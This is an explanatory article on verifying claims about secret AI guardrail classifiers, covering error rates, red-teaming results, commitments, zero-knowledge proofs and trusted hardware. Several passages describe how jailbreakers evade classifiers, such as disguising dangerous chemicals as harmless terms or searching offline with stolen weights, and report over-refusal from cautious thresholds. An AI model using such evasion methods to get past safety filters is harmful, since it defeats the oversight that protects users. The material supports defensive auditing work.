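# Proving safety claims about a guardrail classifier while keeping the classifier secret

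## What is a guardrail classifier, and what can be claimed about one?

A guardrail classifier is a machine-learning model that scores text entering or leaving an AI system for harm and blocks text that scores above a set level. Companies that offer large language models to the public (programs such as ChatGPT or Claude, which write replies to a user's prompt) run these classifiers because a model's own training to refuse dangerous requests is unreliable. Some users write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around that training, and the classifier gives the company a second chance to catch them. The deployer is the organisation that runs the classifier and makes claims about it, and the auditor is the outside firm, public body or researcher that checks those claims.

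A classifier's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which many deployers keep secret. Outsiders then have only the deployer's word that the classifier exists, runs, and works as well as advertised. Cryptographers and hardware makers have developed ways to prove certain statements about a hidden file. Researchers now apply these methods to machine-learning models, including guardrail classifiers, but how useful a proof is depends on which statement it proves.

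### From text to verdict

A typical classifier first turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector x, in which texts of similar meaning tend to lie close together. Its last layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, write this last step as

s(x) = σ(Wᵀx + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

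where W holds the weights of the last layer and b is a constant. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88, and a total of −3 gives about 0.05. The deployer picks a threshold τ. If s(x) > τ, the system blocks the text, and otherwise the text passes.

Other guardrails are small language models that answer "safe" or "unsafe". *OpenGuardrails* (2025) takes the raw values the model assigns to those two words, z_safe and z_unsafe, and converts them into a probability of "unsafe", σ(z_unsafe − z_safe), where σ is the same function as before. This design therefore also compares a score with a threshold.

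Some recent guardrails write out a chain of reasoning before the verdict. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, generated that reasoning several times for each input and found that the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. A plain classifier with 395 million weights matched a reasoning guardrail three times its size, with roughly a hundredth of the computation. Small size is convenient in daily use, but it matters more for cryptographic proofs, because larger models take more work to prove.

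### Where the filter sits

An input classifier scores the prompt before the main model answers, and an output classifier scores the reply. Attackers have exploited this separation, for instance by having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the reply looks harmless to a classifier that doesn't receive the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the prompt. The system also saves computing by running two classifiers in sequence. The first needs less computing, scores everything, and passes what it flags to the second, about 10% of traffic in one version. In production, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, uses a probe for the first stage, which is a very small classifier that works on the main model's internal numbers.

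Such arrangements complicate any claim about "the classifier". A two-stage system blocks a text only if both stages flag it, so a proof about the more compute-intensive second stage alone does not cover texts that the first stage lets through. A proof about a probe would have to cover part of the main model too, because the probe takes its input from there.

"Block" also covers several actions. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers run on every request to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and also check files and web results. A flag can stop a reply midstream or hand the request to a less capable model. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that deployers specify whether they filter prompts, responses or both, which risk categories they have switched on, what threshold they use, and what happens to rejected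 items. Nobody can properly test a claim that leaves any of these unspecified. A single product can use more than one threshold. The experiments in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) used 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses.

### Misses and false alarms

A fictional deployer lets nobody outside the company inspect its classifier. It tests the classifier on an audit set, a collection of labelled examples, with 3,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts. At the chosen threshold, the classifier lets 30 of the harmful prompts through and blocks 50 of the harmless ones. Its miss rate, the share of harmful items it lets through, is 30/3,000 = 1%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless items it blocks, is 50/10,000 = 0.5%. Research papers more often report recall, which is one minus the miss rate (here 99%), and call the false-alarm rate the false-positive rate.

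Lowering the threshold can only catch more harmful prompts and block more harmless ones. Raising it does the opposite. For the fictional classifier the figures might run as follows:

| Threshold | Misses (of 3,000) | Miss rate | False alarms (of 10,000) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.4% | 240 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 1% | 50 | 0.5% |
| 0.8 | 150 | 5% | 8 | 0.08% |

The weights are the same in every row, so a deployer can improve either error rate without improving the classifier. A claim that gives only one of the two rates is therefore nearly uninformative. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) reports this trade-off in a phishing detector that used Claude to score emails. Cutting false alarms from 4.0% to 0.8% of legitimate mail doubled the miss rate, from 6.2% to 12.5%.

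When harmful prompts are rare, even a false-alarm rate of half a percent can mean that most blocked prompts are harmless. Suppose that one prompt in a thousand is harmful and that the deployer handles a million prompts a day. The classifier blocks 990 of the 1,000 harmful prompts and 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so about five out of six blocked prompts are harmless.

Deployers therefore tend to set a tolerable false-alarm rate first and accept the resulting miss rate, which can be high. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Na's plain classifier caught 44.8% of harmful items and the reasoning guardrail caught 10.1%. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that OpenAI's moderation service blocked 46% of harmful medical queries, with almost no false alarms. These numbers are not directly comparable because test sets differ in difficulty, but the fictional deployer's 1% miss rate looks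 optimistic beside them.

Deployers' published figures need the same care. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their early systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of all production traffic, harmful and harmless together. Anthropic's own summary gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The two rates are nearly the same only because nearly all traffic is harmless.

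For Fable 5, Anthropic set its classifiers to trigger on requests that it knew were probably benign, a "safety margin" much larger than at any earlier launch. After users complained, an update described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reduced biology-related hand-overs to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own testing. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Either a more accurate classifier or a higher threshold would produce such reductions, and telling which one did would require comparing the miss rates before and after on the same test.

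Outsiders often cannot work this out themselves. *Poly-Guard* (2025) had to compare guardrails using only their block-or-pass verdicts because several commercial ones, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, return no score.

### Six claims and the falsehoods behind them

The fictional deployer could make six claims about its classifier, which range from a fact about one file to a fact about the world.

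| Claim | What the deployer asserts | False claim that a proof would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The classifier in service is the one that the auditor tested | A weaker classifier substituted, or a model changed after the audit |
| Execution | The classifier scored this particular prompt | A filter skipped |
| Test score | It missed 30 of these 3,000 prompts and wrongly blocked 50 of these 10,000 | A misreported score |
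| Fresh inputs | It misses about 1% of new harmful prompts of the same kind | A classifier fitted to the test |
| Region | It flags every input in a defined region | A hole inside the region |
| Harm reduction | Fewer people come to harm because it runs | None: the claim depends on facts outside the classifier |

Each claim in the table is broader than the one above it, but proving a broader claim does not prove the narrower ones. For example, a classifier could be able to flag every input in some region but not be in use because the deployer has switched it off. Anyone who relies on the filter therefore needs several of these claims together.

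**Identity.** It is hard to notice from outside when one model has been swapped for another. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) gives the example of an insurer whose claims model has passed an audit. If the insurer rejects a claim, the customer cannot tell whether the audited model made the decision. Safeguards can be just as hard to see. WinBuzzer reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had apologised for a hidden safeguard in Fable 5. The safeguard had altered answers, without notice, for users the company suspected of distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's output. Anthropic made the safeguard visible after researchers objected that silent changes could distort their evaluations.

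**Execution.** A filter adds time and cost to every request, so a careless or dishonest deployer has a motive to leave it out. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who advertises a well-known public guardrail, then skips it or runs a modified version. Proof of execution shows that the advertised guardrail ran unmodified for a particular response, but not that it filters well. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails in their experiments, caught only 54% of unsafe items, and they warn developers not to advertise proof of execution as proof of safety.

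**Test score.** A dishonest deployer could count 300 misses and report 30. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "verifiable testing" for proofs that a reported score comes from the declared model and test data. Such a proof rules out a false count, but people must still judge whether the 13,000 prompts were labelled correctly and whether the harmful ones resemble anything an attacker would write.

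**Fresh inputs.** If the auditor drew the 3,000 harmful prompts at random from a much larger pool, and the deployer finished the classifier before seeing any of them, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate on the whole pool is about 0.7% to 1.4%. That inference fails if the deployer knew the prompts beforehand. Luck and colleagues engineered training data so that a model really did score over 99% on the audit set, but scored under 30% on new samples from the same source.

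Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, can find holes but, as Kezins and colleagues point out, rules out only the attacks that were tried. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that the classifier flags every point in a defined region. To obtain one, the deployer must show that even the lowest score in the region is above the threshold. Kezins and colleagues drew box-shaped regions around the vectors of known toxic texts for three classifiers they had trained themselves, and every configuration contained at least one point that the classifier would pass. A claim that the classifiers blocked everything in those regions would have been false, though whether any actual sentence corresponds to such a point is a separate question.

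**Harm reduction.** Whether the filter reduces harm depends only in small part on the classifier's weights. If the filter blocks a prompt, the user may give up, rephrase it, or find the same material elsewhere, and the 30 missed prompts may be the ones that lead to the most harm. No proof about the classifier alone can show that harm has fallen. Proofs of the weaker claims can supply premises for that argument, but it also needs evidence about how people behave.

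### Four tools for a hidden classifier

An auditor with the weights could check the classifier's identity and test scores by running it. Deployers can use four tools to offer the same assurance while keeping the weights secret.

A commitment is a published string that fixes a hidden file, so nobody can swap the file later, without revealing its contents. It works much like a sealed bid in which a builder writes a price on paper, locks it in a box, leaves the box with the client and keeps the key. The client cannot read the price, and the builder can no longer change it. The fictional deployer would publish a commitment to its classifier before the audit, and every later proof would have to refer to that string, so that a substituted model would be detected. A commitment does not guarantee quality, since a deployer can commit to a useless classifier.

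A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else. In a common illustration, Anna holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her colour-blind friend Ben. Ben hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, and shows them again. Anna tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and she would guess correctly twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts. After twenty correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ but still does not know which ball is red. Similarly, the deployer could prove that the committed classifier misses exactly 30 of the 3,000 harmful prompts, or that a given score came from running the committed classifier on a given prompt. The second kind of proof is called a proof of inference. Peng and colleagues note that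 checking such a proof usually takes much less computing than producing it.

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Phones use a TEE to check fingerprints, so an app that requests the check learns whether the finger matched without receiving the print. A deployer could load the classifier and the audit set into a TEE on a rented server and release only the error counts. Anyone relying on those counts would have to trust the hardware's maker, and often the cloud company that runs it, whereas a zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics.

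An attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of which program ran in the TEE and on what data. Whoever runs the program cannot forge the signature, so someone who was not present can rely on the statement. In the example, the attestation would tie the count of 30 misses to one program, one classifier and one audit set. To test whether attestation catches tampering, Jin and colleagues changed a line of code in the guardrail they claimed to run. The attestation failed to match in all ten trials.

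## Why keep the classifier secret, and why then prove anything about it?

Anyone who has the weights can check a test score without cryptography, so proving claims about a hidden classifier is worthwhile only if the deployer has a good reason to hide it. The usual reasons are that attackers could exploit the weights, that the classifier costs money to develop, and that its training data covers dangerous topics.

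### Reasons for hiding the weights

An adversary who has the classifier's weights can search offline for harmful prompts that it fails to block. Without the weights, the adversary has to send every attempt to the deployer, and usually learns only whether the system blocked it. Suppose the fictional deployer's classifier, with its threshold of 0.5, scores one prompt at 0.97 and a reworded version at 0.61. An outsider would learn only that both were blocked, but someone with the weights would see that the rewording nearly worked and could keep trying on their own computer without the deployer noticing.

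When Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its production filter, they made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A computer that scores 100 texts per second would score that many in 33 minutes.

How much a stolen classifier helps depends on the design, though. The adversary also needs a useful answer from the main model, and an exchange classifier scores that answer, which only the main model can produce. Anthropic's first-stage probe works on the internal numbers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is of little use without that model. When the probe passes an exchange on to the second classifier, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's raw score to 0.45 times the second classifier's. A thief with only the second classifier would lack the probe's score, which has more than half the weight.

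The harm from disclosing a classifier also depends on how easily an adversary can change what it reacts to. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) discusses this problem for computer systems that make decisions about people. If a tax authority disclosed the signs of fraud it looks for, cheats would avoid showing them. But a weak, easily altered sign is easier to game than one close to what the authority wants to measure. Similarly, wording is easy to alter, while the substance of a dangerous answer is harder to disguise without making the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss of quality with two attacks that disguise requests and replies. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. A classifier that reacts to substance should therefore lose less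 from disclosure than one that reacts to wording. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that adversaries may find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

Development cost is a valid reason for secrecy, but a commercial one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Anthropic's approach, describes classifiers built by fine-tuning (further training) the company's own Claude models. Publishing them would release variants of a product that Anthropic sells. This is a stronger reason to protect the underlying model than the classifiers, because the paper already describes much of the training method. If rivals copied the classifiers, Anthropic would lose some advantage, but the rivals' users would probably be safer.

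The training data is the most awkward of the three. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a model without refusal training write harmful questions and answers to match it. A deployer plainly shouldn't publish such a collection. It is less clear whether publishing the weights would reveal it. The output classifier was trained partly to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in the example texts, including the harmful ones, and language models trained in this way sometimes reproduce passages they have seen. But by Cunningham and colleagues' arithmetic, a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need only about 188,000 weights, too few to store much text. The danger of the data is therefore always a reason to hide the data, but only sometimes a reason to hide the weights.

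### Does a classifier have a key?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures a full description of it. Only the key, a short secret that its users can easily change, should need to stay hidden. Security engineers have distrusted secret designs ever since, because fewer people examine them for flaws and their owners cannot quickly replace them once they leak. By this reasoning, a guardrail is not secure if making its weights public would cause it to fail.

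A learned classifier has no separate key. Its weights are the decision rule, so anyone who has them has the whole rule. One could treat the weights as the key and publish the design, which is roughly what Anthropic does. Sharma and colleagues described the system's architecture to the people they hired to attack it and published the formula used in training, but they left out certain details "to preserve system security".

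Weights make a poor key, however, because every verdict reveals a little about which texts the classifier blocks, whereas a good cipher protects its key however many messages an attacker intercepts. Changing a key also makes the old one worthless. Changing the weights is less effective, because a classifier retrained on similar data may well have similar blind spots, so a stolen classifier would probably still help an attacker get past its replacement. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on jailbreak attempts and found that two classifiers built from language models agreed with each other more closely than one of them agreed with a probe.

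OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes closer to having a key. Its weights are public, and the deployer supplies a written policy defining what to flag. The deployer can keep this policy private and change it without retraining the model. But the policy has to describe harm in ordinary language, so an adversary can guess most of it.

Even if a system is open, nobody may examine it. Kroll and colleagues cite Heartbleed, a serious security flaw that remained for two years in software whose code anyone could read. They add that reading code helps even less with machine learning, because the code does not contain the rule that the system learned from data. Outsiders would learn about a published classifier mainly by testing it. Having the weights helps with this, because someone who has them can run every test available to someone who doesn't, and can also use them to choose better tests. The weights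 help attackers in the same way, so hiding them denies better methods to both auditors and attackers.

Kerckhoffs's principle therefore doesn't settle what a deployer should publish, but it is still good advice about what to rely on. Weights can leak, and a safety case that would fail if they did is weak.

### Closed and open filters in practice

The most detailed evidence on closed filters comes from Anthropic and is about its own product. Sharma and colleagues used HackerOne, a firm that runs programs paying hackers to find flaws, to invite 405 people to attack a prototype. They estimate that 183 actively took part, for a total of about 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear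 weapons.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. One report seemed to, but the researchers found that a programming error had let text through for up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged it. Because the classifier's verdict was right, a proof about the classifier alone would not have covered this error.

The prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, a rate few companies would accept. Sharma and colleagues then built a different system, focused on chemical weapons, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. It blocked over 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from its training data, while the unguarded model refused 14%. But these attempts were automated. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, not the system with the 0.38-point increase.

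Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report both human attacks and refusals for the same systems. They counted a weakness as high-risk if one attack drew answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk weaknesses | Attempts | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
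| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage, without probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The counts behind this apparent improvement are small. If each attempt is an independent trial, one weakness in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the rate in the top row. Two equally robust systems would produce a gap at least as wide as the one between the top and bottom rows about 15% of the time. The questions and the payments also changed between rounds. None of these rates is a miss rate, because most attempts by paid attackers fail for reasons other than the filter, such as the main model's own refusal.

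Attackers have defeated guardrail classifiers with hidden weights, including earlier versions of Anthropic's, using only queries. Researchers have also built approximate copies of hidden classifiers using only the classifiers' answers to queries.

The evidence for open filters is thinner. Jin and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, whose weights Meta has published, on ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot conversations labelled for toxicity. It missed 46% of the unsafe items and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe ones, and about four in ten of the items it flagged were harmless. This looks poor next to Anthropic's 95%, but secrecy need not be the cause, because Llama Guard 3 covers many kinds of harm, whereas Anthropic trained its classifier for one narrow field and tested it on attacks in that field. The items Llama Guard 3 missed also came from ordinary conversations, not from attacks that relied on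 its weights.

None of the figures above isolates the effect of secrecy. That would require two equally skilled teams to attack the same classifier, with only one team holding the weights. The figures support only a modest claim, that secrecy slows attackers down and forces them to work on the deployer's servers, where the deployer can log their attempts and close their accounts. That seems worth having for filters against the most dangerous uses, but it doesn't fix any of the classifier's flaws.

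### Why a deployer would offer proof

If a deployer keeps its classifier's weights secret, customers can't use them to check its claims. Suppose a hospital would pay $100,000 a year for a chatbot whose filter misses 1% of harmful prompts, but only $20,000 for one whose filter misses 20%. Two sellers claim 1%, and the hospital knows that one is lying but not which, so it offers each the average, $60,000. If the good filter costs $70,000 a year to run, the honest seller would lose money and leaves, so the hospital ends up with the bad filter. Economists call this a market for lemons, after used cars with faults that only the seller knows about.

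With a proof, the honest seller can charge $100,000, so it would be willing to spend up to $30,000 a year on proving its claim. The hospital also has reason to offer the other seller only $20,000, since a seller with a good filter could have proved that it was good. Jin and colleagues make a similar argument about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for users. They expect many agents from unknown developers, some of them malicious, and argue that honest developers in this "low-trust market" could win users and business partners by proving which safety measures they run.

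This works only if a dishonest seller cannot obtain the same proof. A dishonest seller can sometimes obtain proof that a particular public guardrail ran. Jin and colleagues point out that a malicious developer can study the open guardrail, find ways past it, and still present a valid proof that it ran. The hospital should pay extra only for proof of the miss rate, which is the claim it cares about in this example.

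Regulators have a similar problem, and testing from outside doesn't always solve it. Kroll and colleagues recall that Volkswagen designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests. But the tested system can differ from the one in use even when nobody is dishonest. They give the example of American voting machines, whose software in many places must be officially certified before an election. In many cases officials have still used updated, uncertified versions, because they were under pressure to add features or fix faults. Guardrails are prone to the same problem. Anthropic, for example, changed its Fable 5 classifiers after launch.

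Kroll and colleagues note that even if a company publishes its rule, people can still wonder whether it applied that rule to them or singled them out. A user whose biology question Claude hands to a weaker model might well wonder this. The worry is reasonable, because Anthropic applied a hidden safeguard to users it suspected of distillation.

A deployer also has reasons not to publish proofs. Proving an exact miss rate gives critics and rivals a number to quote, and every update to the classifier requires a new commitment and new proofs. Deployers with poor filters will avoid publishing proofs if they can, and those with good filters may not publish them either unless buyers ask for them or the law requires them.

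### The proposal in *Accountable Algorithms*

Cryptographers had the necessary tools long before guardrail classifiers existed. In 2017, Kroll and colleagues, computer scientists and legal scholars, described how governments and companies could use them for automated decisions whose rules must stay secret. Their examples include tax audits, airport screening and credit offers.

They argued that publishing unaccountable software is often not enough to make it accountable, contrary to a common view among legal scholars at the time. Experts struggle to predict what a program will do from its code, and a published rule may not be the one that produced a given decision. Publication can also help cheats, expose trade secrets or reveal private data. It isn't always necessary either, because an organisation can prove important facts about a secret rule. The most basic of these is what they call procedural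 regularity, which means that the organisation fixed its rule before it knew whom the rule would affect, and then applied the same rule to everyone.

To prove this, the organisation publishes three commitments, A, B and C. A fixes the rule, B fixes the information about a particular case, and C fixes the decision. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that applying the rule in A to the information in B gives the decision in C. If A is the same string in every case, the rule is the same too. For a guardrail, A would fix the classifier's weights and threshold, B the prompt, and C the verdict, so the zero-knowledge proof would be a proof of inference.

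With commitments alone, an organisation could commit to gibberish, or later refuse to reveal what it had committed to. Everyone would know that it had misbehaved, but not how, and a court could do little more than assume the worst. The zero-knowledge proof solves this problem because the organisation can produce it only if A contains a rule that yields the decision. If someone later challenges a decision, a court can still order the organisation to reveal the rule and check it against the published string.

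The method can also prove some properties of the rule itself. A lender could prove, for example, that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different. Kroll and colleagues also discuss random choices, using as an example the lottery through which the United States grants 50,000 residence visas a year. Anyone who controls the random numbers can pick the winners, and an employee of an American lottery association went to prison for rigging its draws. The remedy is to compute all random choices from one short starting value, the seed, which combines numbers from several parties so that none of them controls it. A deployer and an auditor could choose test prompts in the same way.

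Other researchers have combined commitments and zero-knowledge proofs for use with government secrets. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies the combination to court-approved surveillance, where a target who learned of an order could sabotage the investigation. Judges, police and companies would publish commitments to their actions, prove that these are consistent, and jointly compute overall statistics. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* goes further and proposes public audits that check secret records against secret rules. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) discusses regulators who must disclose their own algorithmic tools and so risk making them easy to circumvent.

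Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make a rule a good one. A classifier can apply the same rule to every prompt and still miss half of all harmful prompts. Similarly, a proof that software meets its specification is only as useful as the specification. This is a serious limit for guardrails because, as Kezins and colleagues point out, "harmful behavior" has no natural specification in terms of text.

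The Volkswagen case shows another limit. The cheating was part of the car's own software, so a commitment to that software and a proof that it ran would both have been valid, in the test and on the road. A commitment can reveal that a deployer swapped its classifier after the audit, but not that the classifier recognises the audit prompts and behaves well only on those.

The proposal also relies on a court or regulator that can order an organisation to reveal its rule. A company that publishes commitments voluntarily may not be subject to any such authority, so refusing would harm only its reputation, unless the law imposes a duty.

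Unlike visa lotteries, guardrails face adversaries who can request as many decisions as they like. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the statement it proves, but that statement may itself be informative. If the deployer proves that a prompt scored 0.61, it gives an attacker feedback that a hidden classifier normally withholds. Proving only that the score was above the threshold is safer, because the user already knows this from being blocked. Attackers can still learn as much about the classifier from its verdicts as they could without the proof.

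Finally, Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that their methods, though they apply to any computer system, can be inefficient for some uses. A lottery program makes a few simple calculations per applicant. A classifier with hundreds of millions of weights does at least that many multiplications to score a single prompt, and a proof of inference has to cover all of them.

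## How can a test score be proved without showing the weights?

The calculation behind a test score is long but simple. The fictional deployer runs its classifier on 13,000 prompts, compares each prompt's score with the threshold, and counts the verdicts that disagree with the labels. The auditor cannot repeat this without the weights, so needs a proof that the deployer did it correctly.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave what they describe as the first end-to-end demonstration of such proofs for machine-learning models in general. Earlier researchers had mostly built a separate proof system for each type of model, whereas this software accepts any model saved in ONNX, a common file format. Later systems are faster, but the procedure is much the same:

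1. The deployer and the auditor agree on the classifier's architecture (the sequence of operations it performs), the threshold, and what to count.
2. The deployer publishes a commitment to the weights.
3. The auditor gives the deployer the audit set.
4. The deployer runs the classifier on every prompt and keeps all the intermediate results.
5. Software turns the run into a long list of equations, or constraints, which all hold only if every step of the calculation is correct.
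6. The deployer produces a proof that it has weights which match the commitment and satisfy the constraints, and that the classifier misses at most 30 of the 3,000 harmful prompts.
7. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment, the audit set and the claimed figure.

The deployer has to commit to the classifier before seeing the audit set, so that it can't train the classifier on those prompts. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a system for auditing language models, requires this order. In South and colleagues' version, the test set is usually a public benchmark, which the deployer may have seen long before committing. Even with the right order, the auditor can use a secret audit set only once, because the deployer has to see the prompts to run the classifier on them. None of this establishes whether the score carries over to other prompts.

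The auditor may not want to publish 3,000 harmful prompts either. It could publish only a hash of the audit set, a short string that commits the auditor to those prompts. Outsiders could then tell that two classifiers were tested on the same prompts without seeing them. South and colleagues concede that a score on a private test means nothing by itself.

### Whom the proof protects

Completeness means that an honest deployer with a true claim can always produce a proof that the auditor accepts. Soundness means that a dishonest deployer cannot get a false claim accepted, except with negligible probability, which protects the auditor and the customers who rely on the result. Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true, which protects the deployer from an auditor who wants to work out the weights.

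Liang and colleagues put the chance of a successful forgery under their protocol at roughly 1 in 10³⁸. This assumes that nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem, which is infeasible on today's computers. A deployer with a large quantum computer could solve it and forge proofs. An auditor with the same machine still could not extract the weights, because the protocol's secrecy does not depend on the problem being hard.

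A sound protocol also has to be implemented correctly. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm used bugs in Google's proof software, which have since been fixed, to produce a valid-looking proof of a result the firm had not achieved.

Zero-knowledge proofs usually hide a network's weights but not its architecture. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* that existing proofs for image-recognition networks reveal the number, order and size of the layers. This probably matters little for guardrails, since a company can describe a classifier's architecture publicly, as Anthropic has in outline, and still keep the weights secret.

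### A classifier with three secret numbers

Suppose that each prompt consists of just two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and that the classifier computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, with w₁ = 3, w₂ = −2 and b = −4.

At a threshold of 0.5, the deployer can skip the function σ, which maps the total z to the range from 0 to 1, because σ(z) is above 0.5 exactly when z is above 0. The audit set contains two harmful prompts, (5, 4) and (2, 3). For (5, 4), z = 15 − 8 − 4 = 3, so the classifier blocks the prompt. For (2, 3), z = 6 − 6 − 4 = −4, so the classifier misses it. The deployer wants to prove that the classifier misses at most one harmful prompt in the set, without revealing w₁, w₂ or b.

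It first commits to each secret number, using a type of commitment that Liang and colleagues also use:

C₁ = 3G + r₁H, C₂ = −2G + r₂H, C₃ = −4G + r₃H.

G and H are public points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add such points or multiply them by whole numbers, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from C₁ to the 3. The deployer picks r₁, r₂ and r₃ at random and keeps them secret. If these were left out, an auditor could find the 3 by computing G, 2G, 3G and so on until one matched C₁. Real weights, once rounded to whole numbers, also have a small range, so they need the same protection.

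The auditor can now do the linear part of the calculation without help. For the prompt (5, 4), it computes

5C₁ + 4C₂ + C₃ = (15 − 8 − 4)G + (5r₁ + 4r₂ + r₃)H = 3G + rH,

where r stands for the combined random part. The result is a commitment to the correct score, 3, although the auditor cannot tell that it contains a 3.

The threshold test takes more work. Proof systems calculate with whole numbers that wrap around at a very large prime p, like hours on a clock, so −5 is the same number as p − 5 and "greater than zero" has no direct meaning. The deployer uses binary digits instead. To prove that z is at least 1, it commits to four binary digits of z − 1, which are 0010 when z = 3. It then proves that d(1 − d) = 0 for each digit d, which means every digit is 0 or 1, and that the digits add up to z − 1 when multiplied by their place values of 8, 4, 2 and 1. If z were −4, then z − 1 would be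 p − 5, which is too large for four binary digits, so the deployer would have no valid digits to commit to.

To hide which prompt it missed, the deployer also commits to a verdict v for each prompt, with 1 for "block" and 0 for "pass". It proves that v is 0 or 1, and that

v(z − 1) + (1 − v)(−z)

fits into four binary digits. With z = 3, a verdict of 1 gives 2, which fits, and a verdict of 0 gives −3, which doesn't. With z = −4, only a verdict of 0 works. The constraint therefore forces the deployer to use the true verdict. The number of misses, M, is the sum of (1 − v) over the harmful prompts. To prove that M is at most 1, the deployer shows that 1 − M fits into a single binary digit. In the running example it would show that 30 − M fits into five digits, because 31 misses would give −1.

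If the deployer published exact scores instead, an auditor with scores for three suitable prompts could solve three equations to recover all three secret numbers, even though the proof would still be zero-knowledge.

### What to publish

South and colleagues describe several ways of packaging the results. The simplest is to bundle the proofs for all the test items with the classifier's outputs. Anyone can then compute error rates or look for patterns the deployer did not report. This would be reckless for a guardrail, because attackers would learn which 30 harmful prompts get through. Rivals could also train a copy of the classifier on the outputs.

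The deployer can instead prove that all 13,000 individual proofs are valid and reveal only the totals. This takes extra computation, and somebody has to audit the code that does the counting. The totals would also hide a pattern such as all 30 misses being questions about nerve agents, so the auditor should ask for a separate count in each category of harm before the deployer starts proving.

Liang and colleagues let the auditor choose the quantity to prove. One safety measure they suggest is a sum of scores, which doesn't determine the number of misses. At a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.9 and 0.4 include one miss, while two scores of 0.65 include none, yet both pairs add up to 1.3. An auditor checking a guardrail would therefore want the proof to include the threshold test.

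### From three numbers to a billion

A language model does billions of multiplications on a single prompt. Checking each one separately would take the auditor as much work as running the model. Many recent systems avoid this with a method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about one number.

Suppose the deployer has committed to the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2, which add up to 10, but claims they add up to 11. The numbers can be arranged in two rows, (3, 1) and (4, 2), with totals of 4 and 6. The straight line 4 + 2X gives these totals at X = 0 and X = 1. The auditor asks the deployer for this line and checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum. To support a sum of 11, the deployer has to send a false line, such as 4 + 3X. The auditor then picks a random X, say 10. The false line gives 34 and the true line gives 24, so the deployer now has to defend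 another false number. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, and the auditor chooses from about 2²⁵⁵ values of X, so the false line has practically no chance of matching the true one at the chosen X.

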